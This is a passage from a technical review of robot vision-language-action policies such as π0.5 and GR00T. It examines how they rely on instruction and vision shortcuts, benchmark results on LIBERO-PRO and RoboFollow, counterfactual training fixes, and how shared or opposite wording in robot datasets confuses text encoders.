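π0.7, which the company announced in April 2026, is the strongest counter-evidence. Ai and colleagues tested it without task-specific fine-tuning in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. There were 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. All three models could handle simple requests such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was clearly better at indirect ones, such as a request for something to eat soup with.

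Two other tests are more like RoboFollow because they combine familiar objects and places in ways that contradict the training data. One is the reversed table-clearing task mentioned earlier. In the other, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had only collected data for the opposite direction. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on this task too.

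Here, however, success depended on adding generated goal images to the prompt, so the image generator helped interpret the instruction. The method is practical, but its success is weaker evidence that the policy itself had learned to connect a new combination of words with behaviour.

The variety of training data seems to matter apart from its quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most diverse fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the most diverse data did much worse on new short tasks, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. This supports training on varied data, but most of these tasks don't test whether the robot can choose between competing instructions in one scene.

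More detailed prompts help the model use such mixed data. A prompt can include how well and how fast the robot performed in a recording, so the model doesn't have to treat clumsy and skilful demonstrations as equally good ways to follow the same instruction. When the team added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, performance kept improving if the prompts included this information but could get worse if they didn't.

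Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish what is new in such a large dataset. Their best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. π0.7 did only part of this when given the whole task at once, but did much better when a person gave it instructions for each step. A search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with a recording from DROID, a public dataset.

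The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID recording shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is close to the sweet potato task, though with a different robot and object. RoboFollow's designers, by contrast, know exactly which phrases and layouts are new, but only because its training set is so small.

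The nine policies in RoboFollow don't include π0.7, so the results don't show whether it would avoid the same shortcuts after narrow fine-tuning. That question became more practical in October 2026, when Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* that developers can upload their own data and fine-tune the company's latest models. π0.5 also had broad pretraining, yet after fine-tuning on RoboFollow its average intent score was 92.1% in familiar situations and 38.5% when the instructions recombined familiar words.

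## Instructions that trigger a trained movement: π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO-PRO

After fine-tuning on RoboFollow, π0.5 needed the instruction but often failed when the objects swapped positions, as an instruction-keyed policy would. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are instruction-keyed. They watched what the robots did in failed attempts, changed the policies' internal states, and then changed the training data.

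### What LIBERO-PRO changes

LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks with only tiny shifts in where the objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced *LIBERO-PRO*, a benchmark that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told a VLA to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. They reported that models with scores above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0%, and blamed rote memorisation.

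Some of the early scores came from faulty code. For reworded instructions and new tasks, the released program took the instruction from a file name that still contained the original one, so the robot received the old instruction while the program checked whether it had completed the new task. Chen and colleagues corrected this, then checked that the new tasks were possible. A script that read the target's name from the instruction and knew every object's exact position completed 90 of 100 new tasks in the Object suite, while π0.5 completed 11.0%.

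These are the corrected success rates, averaged over LIBERO's four suites. Changed backgrounds are missing because the public release lacks the necessary files.

| Test | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 92% |
| Objects with a new appearance | 87% | 77% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | 26% | 20% |

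Rewording and new appearances are nuisance changes, since the trained movement usually still works. The last two are counterfactual changes. π0.5 would average about 59% over all four changes, which would look like moderate robustness and hide the difference between its results on the two kinds.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to LIBERO-PRO, tests 17 policies on 42 kinds of change. It is more cautious than its predecessor about why policies fail, noting that the failures don't by themselves establish memorisation. Its language changes are all nuisance changes, which reword the instruction without changing the task. π0.5 scored 93.3% both with instructions reworded in advance and with no changes at all.

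### A grounded policy and a lookup

Chen and colleagues describe two idealised policies. The grounded one is

π_ground(a|s,ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))).

Here r(ℓ) is what the instruction refers to, such as the towel and the space next to the microwave, and g finds those things in the current scene s. The instruction-keyed one is

π_lookup(a|s,ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)).

The function f turns a sentence into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and ℓ_j is the j-th instruction from training. The lookup finds the training instruction most similar to the new one and performs the movement paired with it.

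Suppose the towel was always on the left of the counter during training and the pot always on the right. Both policies then reach left when told to "put the towel next to the microwave" and right when told to do the same with the pot. If the towel and the pot trade places, the grounded policy reaches right for the towel, but the lookup policy still reaches left and picks up the pot.

A lookup that matches each new request to the closest trained instruction can fail in two ways. "Put the towel behind the microwave" may be closest to the trained instruction about the towel, in which case the robot repeats the old task. Another new request may be closest to a different trained instruction, in which case the robot switches to a task nobody requested.

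### Why both policies fit the demonstrations

In training, as described earlier, π0.5 and GR00T receive a mixture x_t = (1−t)x₀ + t·x₁ of noise and a recorded movement, and predict x₁ − x₀. Rearranging the equation for x_t gives

x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − x_t)/(1−t).

The network already has x_t and t, so x₁ is the only unknown. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average over all demonstrations that fit the input:

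v*(x_t, t | s, ℓ) = E[x₁ − x₀ | x_t, t, s, ℓ].

If each sentence is paired with one narrow family of movements, ℓ almost determines x₁. Replacing the scene and the sentence with the key k(ℓ) then barely changes this average, so a lookup can get nearly as low a loss as a grounded policy.

For example, suppose the towel is always 4 cm to the left, so the sideways distance x₁ is always −4 cm. With x₀ = 1 and t = 0.5, the mixture is −1.5 and the correct prediction is −5. The lookup can calculate this exactly as (−4 + 1.5)/0.5, without using the towel's observed position.

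Now suppose half the demonstrations have the towel 4 cm to the right and half have it 4 cm to the left. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the direction, so the lookup's best prediction is the average, 0. That is off by 4 cm every time, a squared error of 16. A policy that looks for the towel can still reduce the error to zero.

The argument shows that the loss allows a lookup, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. It does predict that more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on a quarter, half or all of LIBERO's demonstrations for the same number of steps. In every suite, success with swapped positions or a new task stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

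Reinforcement learning on the original tasks didn't help either. After 40 rounds, no score for swapped positions or new tasks had changed by more than four points. This is to be expected, because a model can already earn the reward on the original tasks by looking up a trained movement.

### What the robot did when it failed

Chen and colleagues made targeted changes to the instructions and scenes to see what π0.5 did instead of the requested task. A person compared each of π0.5's 381 attempts with the original task, the requested task and the other trained tasks.

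| Suite | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of trained tasks | Followed or nearly followed the change | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The first three columns show familiar behaviour, which made up 69% of π0.5's attempts. π0.5 followed or nearly followed the change in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. On the same 381 tests, GR00T showed familiar behaviour in 73%, followed or nearly followed the change in 14%, and moved incoherently in 13%.

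These shares depend on which changes the team chose to make. In 90 of the tests, the familiar behaviour could still be correct, for instance because the target had moved by only 10 cm. Without those tests, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87%. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a second person labelled 117 attempts and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

The Goal suite gives the best evidence that the instruction works as a lookup for trained movements, because its ten tasks share one scene. When several parts of the instruction were changed at once, π0.5 carried out a different trained task in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored the instruction would not be expected to switch tasks.

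The evidence from the Spatial suite is more ambiguous. π0.5 put the bowl in its old place in all 30 tests that named a new destination, but each of those scenes had appeared with only one task in training, so a policy that chose its movement from the scene alone would have done the same. The 200 repetitions of the original task therefore can't all count as evidence that the instruction selects the movement.

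### Following the wrong object

In the Object suite, the team moved objects and left the instruction unchanged. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it, or nearly did, in 25 of 30 attempts. When they swapped the target with another object, π0.5 repeated its original behaviour in 25 of 30.

They then combined the two changes, putting another object where the target normally stood and shifting that object by 10 cm. In all nine attempts, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. In the kitchen example, you ask for the towel, but the pot is in the towel's usual place, and when someone pushes the pot aside, the robot follows it.

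π0.5 evidently used its camera to guide the hand, since a robot that replayed fixed coordinates would have closed its gripper on empty space. But it evidently did not use the camera to check whether it was reaching for the object in the instruction. There were only nine attempts, though all had the same result.

Li (2025) had already reported in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* that VLAs link an object's name to where the object was in training. These nine attempts show that this location is a rough area, within which the policy still adjusts to what it sees.

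### Reading the chosen task from the internal state

Chen and colleagues next asked whether the wrongly chosen task was visible inside π0.5. Its action module reads vectors called keys and values, which the backbone computes from the image and the instruction. The team took 45 attempts from the Goal suite in which the robot had carried out a different trained task.

For each attempt, they kept the image fixed and computed these vectors once with the changed instruction and once with each of the ten trained instructions. They then ranked the trained instructions by how similar their vectors were to those from the changed instruction. The instruction for the task the robot actually carried out ranked first in 34 of 45 cases and in the top three in 43. A random ranking would put it first in four or five.

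A simple comparison of the words in the instructions ranked the same task first in 22 cases. Much of the robot's choice therefore follows from surface wording, but the internal state contains information beyond the wording. Mixing vectors from different scenes in the comparison reduced the figure to 7, presumably because differences between the images obscured differences between the instructions.

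The readout is a correlation, and it covers only attempts that the team already knew had ended in another trained task. It doesn't show that the ranking would have predicted which attempts would go wrong.

### Replacing the state

When the team replaced π0.5's state with one from another task, as described in the first section, the arm ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 attempts and in none of the controls. The attempts covered 50 pairs of tasks, with four attempts per pair. In every pair the arm moved further towards the other object than in the controls, but it ended nearer that object in all four attempts for only 25 pairs, and in none for 21. With GR00T, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 121 of 200 attempts.

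The inserted state also included the other task's image, so the sentence may not have caused the result. The result doesn't show that the policy searches a list, although the formula for the lookup might suggest it does.

The robot never completed the other task, but this isn't strong evidence that the state lacked the necessary information. The inserted image came from the start of the other task and never changed, so the policy could no longer see where its hand was relative to the object. Completions of the original task also fell from 200 to none.

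A smaller test on recordings from a real UR5e robot arm does separate the two inputs, by replacing either the part of the state that came from the instruction or the part that came from the image. Replacing the instruction part redirected the predicted movement to the other target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and replacing the image part did so in about a fifth. The robot didn't carry out these movements, so the test shows only how the policy would have started each attempt.

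Li's experiments with the older π0 show that inserting a recorded internal state can make the policy complete a task if it still receives live images. Li recorded the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words, averaged them over 20 demonstrations of a task, and added the average back while π0 ran with a blank instruction. Average success across three LIBERO suites rose from 22% to 86%. The vectors aren't purely linguistic, because those positions also receive information from the image.

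Li then used the averages of two tasks, m₁ and m₂, to combine parts of both. At each moment the method adds

(1 − 2α)(m₁ − m₂)

to the current vectors h, with α rising from 0 to 1. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end. π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, but couldn't put the cream cheese on the cabinet. On 20 new combinations like this one, the method raised its success from 9% to 83%. π0 could therefore make the required movements, and what it lacked was a way to select them from the instruction. Li had to choose the two source tasks by hand, so the method isn't a general solution.

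### Making one sentence require different movements

The argument about the loss suggests training on data in which the same sentence requires different movements in different scenes, so that a model can't fit the data by looking up a movement for each sentence. Chen and colleagues call their version of this equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), where "equivariant" means that the movement changes along with the scene. CAST instead keeps the image and changes the instruction.

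In LIBERO, the team made the new demonstrations from the existing ones:

1. Mirror the positions of the objects, for example from left to right. In some tasks, also shift them.
2. Mirror the path of the robot's hand in the same way, but leave the robot's base where it is.
3. Replay the path in the simulator and record the movement that the arm actually makes.
4. Keep the recording only if it completes the task.

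The replay is necessary because the arm has to bend differently to reach a mirrored position, so reversing the signs of the recorded commands would not always produce a working demonstration.

ECT's second part concerns the order of training. Instead of drawing demonstrations independently, it puts each original (s, ℓ, a) in the same update as its counterpart (s′, ℓ, a′):

L_ECT = E[ L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′) ].

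L is the ordinary imitation loss. On average, training on pairs changes the weights in the same direction as ordinary training on equal numbers of originals and counterparts. Any further benefit must come from having equal numbers of each or from less noisy updates. In π0.5, the two halves of a pair also share the noise x₀ and t, and the team acknowledges that it hasn't separated these effects.

### The mirror that failed

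In the first attempt on the Object suite, mirroring the scenes from front to back lowered success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals, because the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image. The policy received nearly the same image and the same sentence paired with two different movements. In the earlier example, this is like having the towel on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half, with a camera that can't show which side it is on.

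Mirroring from left to right gave 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror gave 97%, which supports the explanation that the models can learn from the extra demonstrations when the scenes look different. But these models, each trained on the Object suite alone, still succeeded in at most 8% of trials with swapped objects. Training on all four suites together produced larger gains.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

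For the main comparison, the team trained π0.5 on the four suites with its language model frozen, and gave every version the same number of steps and examples. The figures are averages over the suites and three training runs.

| Training | Original tasks | Swapped positions | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 95% | 36% | 21% |
| With ECT's extra demonstrations | 95% | 56% | 30% |
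| With extra demonstrations and pairing | 96% | 59% | 28% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. When object positions were swapped, pairing added two to five points in three suites and nothing in the Object suite. The mirrored scenes could in principle have revealed the test layouts, but even the closest match differed by an average of 6.4 cm per object.

GR00T's average with swapped positions rose from 1% to 20% with the extra demonstrations. Part of that gain may instead come from training the new model on all four suites, since each official model was trained on only one.

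CALVIN is a cleaner test of pairing because the drawer, slider and buttons are in different places in each scene, so the original data already contain the same instruction with different movements. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on three scenes and tested it in the fourth. Pairing the existing demonstrations, without adding any, raised the share of five-instruction chains completed from 58% to 76% and the average number of instructions completed per chain from 3.63 to 4.28. HULC had averaged 0.67 in a new scene. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the 18-point gain could be chance.

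In the trial on the UR5e arm, every model trained on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One model's demonstrations all used the same layout, while the others had 100 demonstrations in each of four layouts.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
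| A can with a new appearance in new positions | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

(For the last row, the team retrained the models in the second and third columns without the one layout that matched the test.)

This is close to the experiment missing from RoboFollow. Varying the layout without adding data made a large difference, which suggests that the single layout was a major cause of RoboFollow's failures too. The added benefit of pairing is less certain, since chance could explain the difference between 30 and 35 successes.

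### Distinctions the new data did not contain

ECT reduced the familiar behaviour without eliminating it. When the team repeated the 381 tests with ECT, the robot followed or nearly followed the change in 48% of them and fell back on familiar behaviour in 47%. The official π0.5 had followed or nearly followed the change in 27%, but its training differed in other ways as well.

In the Spatial suite, the ECT model still repeated the original task mostly when the instruction named a new object. In those cases, both models usually picked up the black bowl as before and completed the original task, the official model in 22 of 30 attempts and the ECT model in 21. When the instruction named a new destination, the official model still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts, but the ECT model did so in only 3.

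Every training instruction in that suite is about a black bowl. The extra demonstrations changed the positions of the bowl and the destinations, but the robot still always had to pick up the bowl. A policy could therefore learn to look for the destination and still ignore the name of the object. To fix that, the training data would need scenes in which the robot has to pick up the bowl for one instruction and, say, the cookie box for another.

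The study tested only models fine-tuned for particular tasks, and only on fairly simple manipulation. It doesn't show whether a general model such as π0.7 has the same problem before fine-tuning.

### Two routes from the sentence to the arm

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, from November 2026, separates the instruction shortcut from the vision shortcut more directly. It changes the requested object but not the scene, as the first section described, and uses five scenes in which the two shortcuts and a grounded policy would each lead the robot to a different place. The table shows where each robot first closed its gripper.

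| Model | Original target's place | Named object's training place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly used the scene and the last three mostly used the sentence, but almost none of the attempts reached the requested object.

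This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually went for the original object in the same suite. The layout may explain part of the difference, because every task in the Object suite places its target in one of two positions. If the original object and the newly named one shared a position in training, a policy that uses the instruction to look up a trained movement will return to that position and pick up the original object, as if it had ignored the instruction. Some failures that look like vision shortcuts may therefore be instruction shortcuts.

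The study also finds that π0.5 does more than look up a trained movement. When an object moves, the vectors for its name direct 6.4 times as much attention to its new location as to an average part of the image, compared with 0.8 times for π0. So π0.5 appears to locate the object, even though its arm usually goes elsewhere.

To find out why, the study blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the action module. In the image route, parts of the image receive information from the object's name, and the action module then reads the image. In the direct route, the action module reads the instruction itself. When the target had swapped places with another object, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route lowered this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct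 route blocked.

Once an object has moved, the route through the image favours its new position, while the direct route still favours the old one. Both routes lead to the same place in the original scenes, so training does not favour the route through the image.

The study turns this into a correction that needs no training. If v is the model's normal prediction, v_g is the change that the image route makes to it and v_d the change that the direct route makes, the robot follows

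v + 5v_g − v_d.

Suppose the normal prediction is 1 cm to the left (−1), but the target is now on the right. The image route contributes +0.4 and the direct route −0.8. The corrected movement is −1 + 2 + 0.8 = +1.8, so the arm moves 1.8 cm to the right, towards the target.

In the Object suite with swapped positions, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The team had chosen the weights 5 and 1 partly using episodes from the same test. On tasks and starting positions not used for that choice, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

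The counterfactual action guidance that Fang and colleagues proposed strengthens both routes, which can reduce correct reaches. For the alphabet soup, it lowered them from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

ECT also reached 40.8% on this test when the team trained all of π0.5's weights, and 70.8% when they froze the language model. The November method can only strengthen links between words and objects that the model already has. It added no correct reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right bottle, and it barely helped π0. ECT can teach a missing link, but it needs demonstrations in which that link matters.

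## Robot datasets in which tasks share wording: RLBench and Open X-Embodiment

The extra demonstrations in ECT deliberately paired one sentence with several movements, so that π0.5 had to look for the object. Robot datasets also contain sentences shared by several tasks, usually by accident. RLBench, a simulated benchmark, uses "press the light switch" both for turning a lamp on and for turning it off. Shared wording can help a robot learn, make no difference, or leave it unable to tell which task is meant, and counting repeated sentences doesn't show which effect it has.

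### Four ways to share words

Most repetition comes from recording one task many times. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2020) provides an unlimited supply of demonstrations for each of 100 hand-designed tasks. The reach needed to "open box" changes with the box's position, but the task stays the same and the camera shows where to reach. This variety is useful. *DROM* (Pomponi, Felici and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot to pick up a cup using either one or four human demonstrations, which a program expanded into 300 training trajectories in both cases. Success rose from 28% with one demonstration to 86% with four, because the right side to grasp depends on how the cup stands.

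The same instruction can also refer to different tasks in different scenes. In the kitchen example from the first section, "tidy up" meant moving the towel at the counter but the spoon at the table, so a robot that can see where it is can select the right task.

The scene doesn't always show which object an instruction means. If two bottles are on the table, "pick up the bottle" fits both. When Watts and Cui (2026) reworded LIBERO's instructions in *Rephrase Before You Act*, a general noun such as "bottle" or "stand" could match several objects in view. Of 23 significant comparisons for π0.5, they discarded 8 in which the vaguer wording had done worse, since its ambiguity might have been the reason.

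Finally, opposite tasks can have nearly the same wording, such as "open box" and "close box". A system that relies on sentence similarity may confuse them, even though each instruction is unambiguous.

H(T|s,ℓ), the uncertainty that remains when the robot knows both the sentence and the scene, is above zero only where the robot still has a choice. In this table, the two alternatives in each row are equally common.

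| Example | Bits left when the sentence is known | Bits left when the scene is known too |
|---|---|---|
| "Open box", with the box in either of two places | 0 | 0 |
| "Tidy up", at the counter or the table | 1 | 0 |
| "Pick up the bottle", with two bottles in view | 1 | 1 |
| "Open box" and "close box" | 0 | 0 |

Only the two bottles leave one bit of uncertainty that training on this data cannot remove. The zeros for "open box" and "close box" mean that the words are enough in principle to identify the task, but they don't show whether a particular encoder distinguishes the two phrases.

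### "Press the light switch"

RLBench files the two lamp tasks under the labels lamp_on and lamp_off, and each has several descriptions. Suppose that a fraction p of the requests to "press the light switch" belong to lamp_on. A method that sees only the text must treat all these requests alike, so it answers lamp_on with the same probability q every time. Its accuracy is

pq + (1−p)(1−q).

If both tasks are equally common, p is ½ and the accuracy is ½ for any value of q. A larger language model can't improve on this, because the sentence lacks the information needed to tell the tasks apart. If 80% of the requests belonged to lamp_on, a method could score 80% by always giving that answer, but that score would come from the dataset's proportions.

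A single image from the start of an episode identifies the task if every lamp_on episode starts with a dark bulb and every lamp_off episode starts with a lit one. If the bulb is out of view or looks the same in both tasks, the bit of uncertainty remains.

If pressing the switch toggles the lamp, both tasks require the same movement, so a robot can complete either without knowing which one is meant. The shared sentence is then a problem only for a program that has to name the task. But when the instruction could refer to either of two bottles, a robot that guesses wrong picks up the wrong one.

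If the bulb is always dark at the start of lamp_on, the policy can press the button without reading the instruction, which is the vision shortcut again. Someone who says "turn off the light" when it is already off wants the robot to do nothing. A policy trained only on lamp_on and lamp_off has never seen this case and might well turn the light on.

### Matching instructions by their letters

*Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions* (Yelamanchi, October 2026) measured how well simple text matching can identify an RLBench task. The study used 296 fixed descriptions of 62 tasks from the benchmark's files. It left out 44 other tasks, mostly because the simulator assembles their descriptions while it runs or because the text needed more processing.

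In each of 80 trials, a program picked one description per task at random as the reference and used the other 234 descriptions as queries. For each query, a method had to find the task with the most similar reference. Guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The last column comes from a separate 30-trial comparison in which each task had either one or two references and the queries stayed the same.

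| What the method compares | Average | Lowest and highest trial | Gain from a second reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of three to five letters (character TF-IDF) | 61.3% | 55.2% to 66.8% | 7.0 points |
| Letters and words combined | 60.9% | 53.8% to 67.7% | 5.9 points |
| Words, with a standard search formula (BM25) | 55.6% | 51.1% to 62.1% | 10.2 points |
| Words and pairs of words (word TF-IDF) | 54.9% | 47.8% to 61.6% | 7.4 points |
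| Words reduced to at most 32 broad patterns (LSA) | 52.8% | 47.0% to 60.8% | 4.3 points |

All the TF-IDF methods give more weight to pieces of text that appear in few descriptions. Comparing letters probably works best because it can still match words with different endings or spelling mistakes, which RLBench's descriptions contain.

Changing only the reference wording moved the best method's score by up to 11.6 points. It can also change which method scores highest. With the first description in each file as the reference, the combined method scored 63.8% and letters alone scored 62.9%, although letters alone did slightly better on average.

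The light switch accounts for almost none of the errors. Yelamanchi excluded it from these scores, which removed at most two queries per trial. With it included, the score is 61.0% if either label is accepted and 60.9% if only the original label is. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore involve sentences that a person could probably assign correctly. For example, BM25 matched "open the microwave door" to the task of opening a door. The letter-based method matched "plug the charger into the mains" to unplugging the charger, an easy mistake when comparing letters, since "unplug" contains "plug".

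These results concern word matching on text written by the benchmark's developers. Yelamanchi prepared a script for a neural sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but reported no scores for it. The study used no images or robots.

### Where sentence encoders put opposite commands

Pomponi and colleagues tested that same encoder on robot commands. Their system compares an operator's request with example sentences for each skill and chooses the skill whose examples are most similar. On 600 requests for six skills, it was right 86.2% of the time. Choosing among six skills is much easier than choosing among 62 tasks, so this result doesn't show that the neural encoder is better than letter matching. A more informative result is that the system mistook 13% of the requests to close a drawer for requests to open it.

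The team tried to catch doubtful cases by using the encoder's answer only when exactly one skill was similar enough, and passing all other requests to a large language model. Of 600 single-skill requests, 220 passed this check, and the encoder got 199 of them right (about 90%). The language model got 274 of the other 380 right. The combined accuracy was 79%, lower than the encoder alone, although the two tests may have used different requests.

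Encoders have a similar problem with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example in which people rated two sentences as near-perfect paraphrases. A widely used encoder gave that pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. Most of the encoders compared failed on the same example. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes high similarity for pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and uses contrasting sentences from a language model to train encoders to separate them. "Close" isn't a grammatical negation of "open", so these results are only indirect evidence about robot commands, but Pomponi and colleagues' drawer errors are consistent with them.

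Two instructions can have very similar embeddings that still preserve the difference between them. Suppose an encoder represents "open the drawer" as (1, 0.1) and "close the drawer" as (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.98, but the second number is positive for one and negative for the other. A program that compares only cosines will score them as almost identical, but a policy network that receives the whole vector can learn to use the sign.

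*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports something similar in a model that matches images with text. Adding "not" to a description moves its vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the original and negated vectors have equal length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. Ranking images by the direction of the move was correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder therefore retains some information about negation that the ordinary similarity score does not capture.

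A robot policy can learn opposite commands when its training data contain both. In a test from *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), a version of π0 had to open or close the left or right of two kettles, and it succeeded in 78 of 80 trials. But only a closed kettle can be opened, so the policy might have inferred the action from the lid and needed the instruction only to choose between left and right. The state of a drawer or box also often shows which of two opposite commands makes sense. This helps a robot avoid confusing the commands, but it also makes such confusion harder to detect.

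The choice of encoder affects how well a robot handles new wordings. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) swaps encoders inside one policy and tests it on paraphrases absent from the training data. The policy succeeded 11.3% of the time without language and 37.4% with a simple code in place of the words. Success rose to 44.5% with T5-base, an encoder from 2019, and 55.6% with the newer NeoBERT. The language models from two vision-language models, with eight to twelve times as many parameters as NeoBERT, scored 55.0% and 54.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The comparison suggests that an encoder for short commands doesn't need to be very large.

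### What the dataset audit counted

Robot policies learn most of their commands from a few large collections. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories and over twenty kinds of robot. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examines the instructions in four Open X-Embodiment datasets, along with LIBERO and several collections for comparison.

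| Dataset | Sentences counted | Distinct instructions | Distinct words | Instructions with a negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, kitchen tasks | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 | 0 |
| TacoPlay, robot play | 214,000 | 403 | 74 | 0 |
| BRIDGE, the predecessor of BridgeData V2 | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 | 27 |
| Language Table, pushing blocks | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 | 26 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 | 0 |
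| ALFRED, for comparison | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 | 22 |

Wanna and colleagues conclude that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the first five datasets are unique, mainly because each command goes with many recordings. That percentage is misleading because they must have counted the same instruction again at each time step, or done something close to it. Their count for RT-1 alone is 3.7 million, but Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining*, put the whole of Open X-Embodiment at just over a million trajectories.

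Counting a sentence once per time step greatly lowers the percentage that are distinct. If every recording had 40 time steps and a unique instruction, only 1 in 40 of the counted sentences, or 2.5%, would be distinct. LIBERO's figure seems to use a different unit, since 6,500 sentences for 130 tasks is exactly 50 per task, a plausible number of demonstrations. The percentages therefore can't be compared across datasets.

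The numbers of distinct instructions and words don't have this problem, and they are low. RT-1's 49 words include "banana", "sponge" and "jalapeno", and most of its instructions follow templates such as "move coke can near water bottle". Only four words, "move", "pick", "open" and "close", appear in every robotics dataset in the audit, and the last two are the opposites that the drawer system had trouble with.

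The words also come in predictable combinations. In RT-1, people often asked the robot to pick a banana but never to move one, and "knock" appears mostly with cans, though a robot could just as well knock over an upright sponge. Across the datasets, most objects appear with fewer than ten verbs, so a policy can use the object in view to predict the verb.

These datasets contain almost no negation. Conditional instructions are also rare, with none in RT-1, TacoPlay or LIBERO, two in BRIDGE and six in Language Table. A policy trained on these datasets would have to rely almost entirely on its pretrained language model to understand "the apple that is not rotten".

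The audit covers only text, so it can't show how often a repeated sentence leaves it unclear what the robot should do. Recording "pick banana" a thousand times with the banana in different places adds useful variety, even though it lowers the share of unique sentences.

Watts and Cui count 130 tasks in the full LIBERO benchmark, and the audit found 112 distinct instructions, so some tasks must share an instruction if each has only one. The uncertainty H(T|ℓ) is then at least (36/130)·log₂ 2, or 0.28 bits, which is its value if 18 instructions cover two tasks each. The scene probably resolves most of this uncertainty, since 90 of the tasks belong to a group whose scenes vary from task to task.

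Shared wording like this should help grounding, as ECT's extra demonstrations did. But the official π0.5 model for LIBERO was trained only on the other 40 tasks, so it missed most of that benefit.

### What paraphrasing fixes

Wanna and colleagues suggest using language models to paraphrase existing instructions, which would increase their variety without new recordings. There is good evidence that this makes policies less sensitive to wording. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the original OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial suite. It succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the training instruction and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

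They then trained the policy further on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, which took about an hour. Afterwards, paraphrasing an instruction no longer lowered success. A control model given the same extra training with the original instructions still lost 32 points. The improvement carried over to phrasings withheld from training. Success depended on the instruction as much as before, so the policy hadn't become robust by ignoring language.

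Running the policy on three paraphrases at every step and choosing the most central of the three outputs was much less effective. It reached 53.2%, which is hard to distinguish from the result with a single paraphrase. This voting can cancel errors that differ between paraphrases, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

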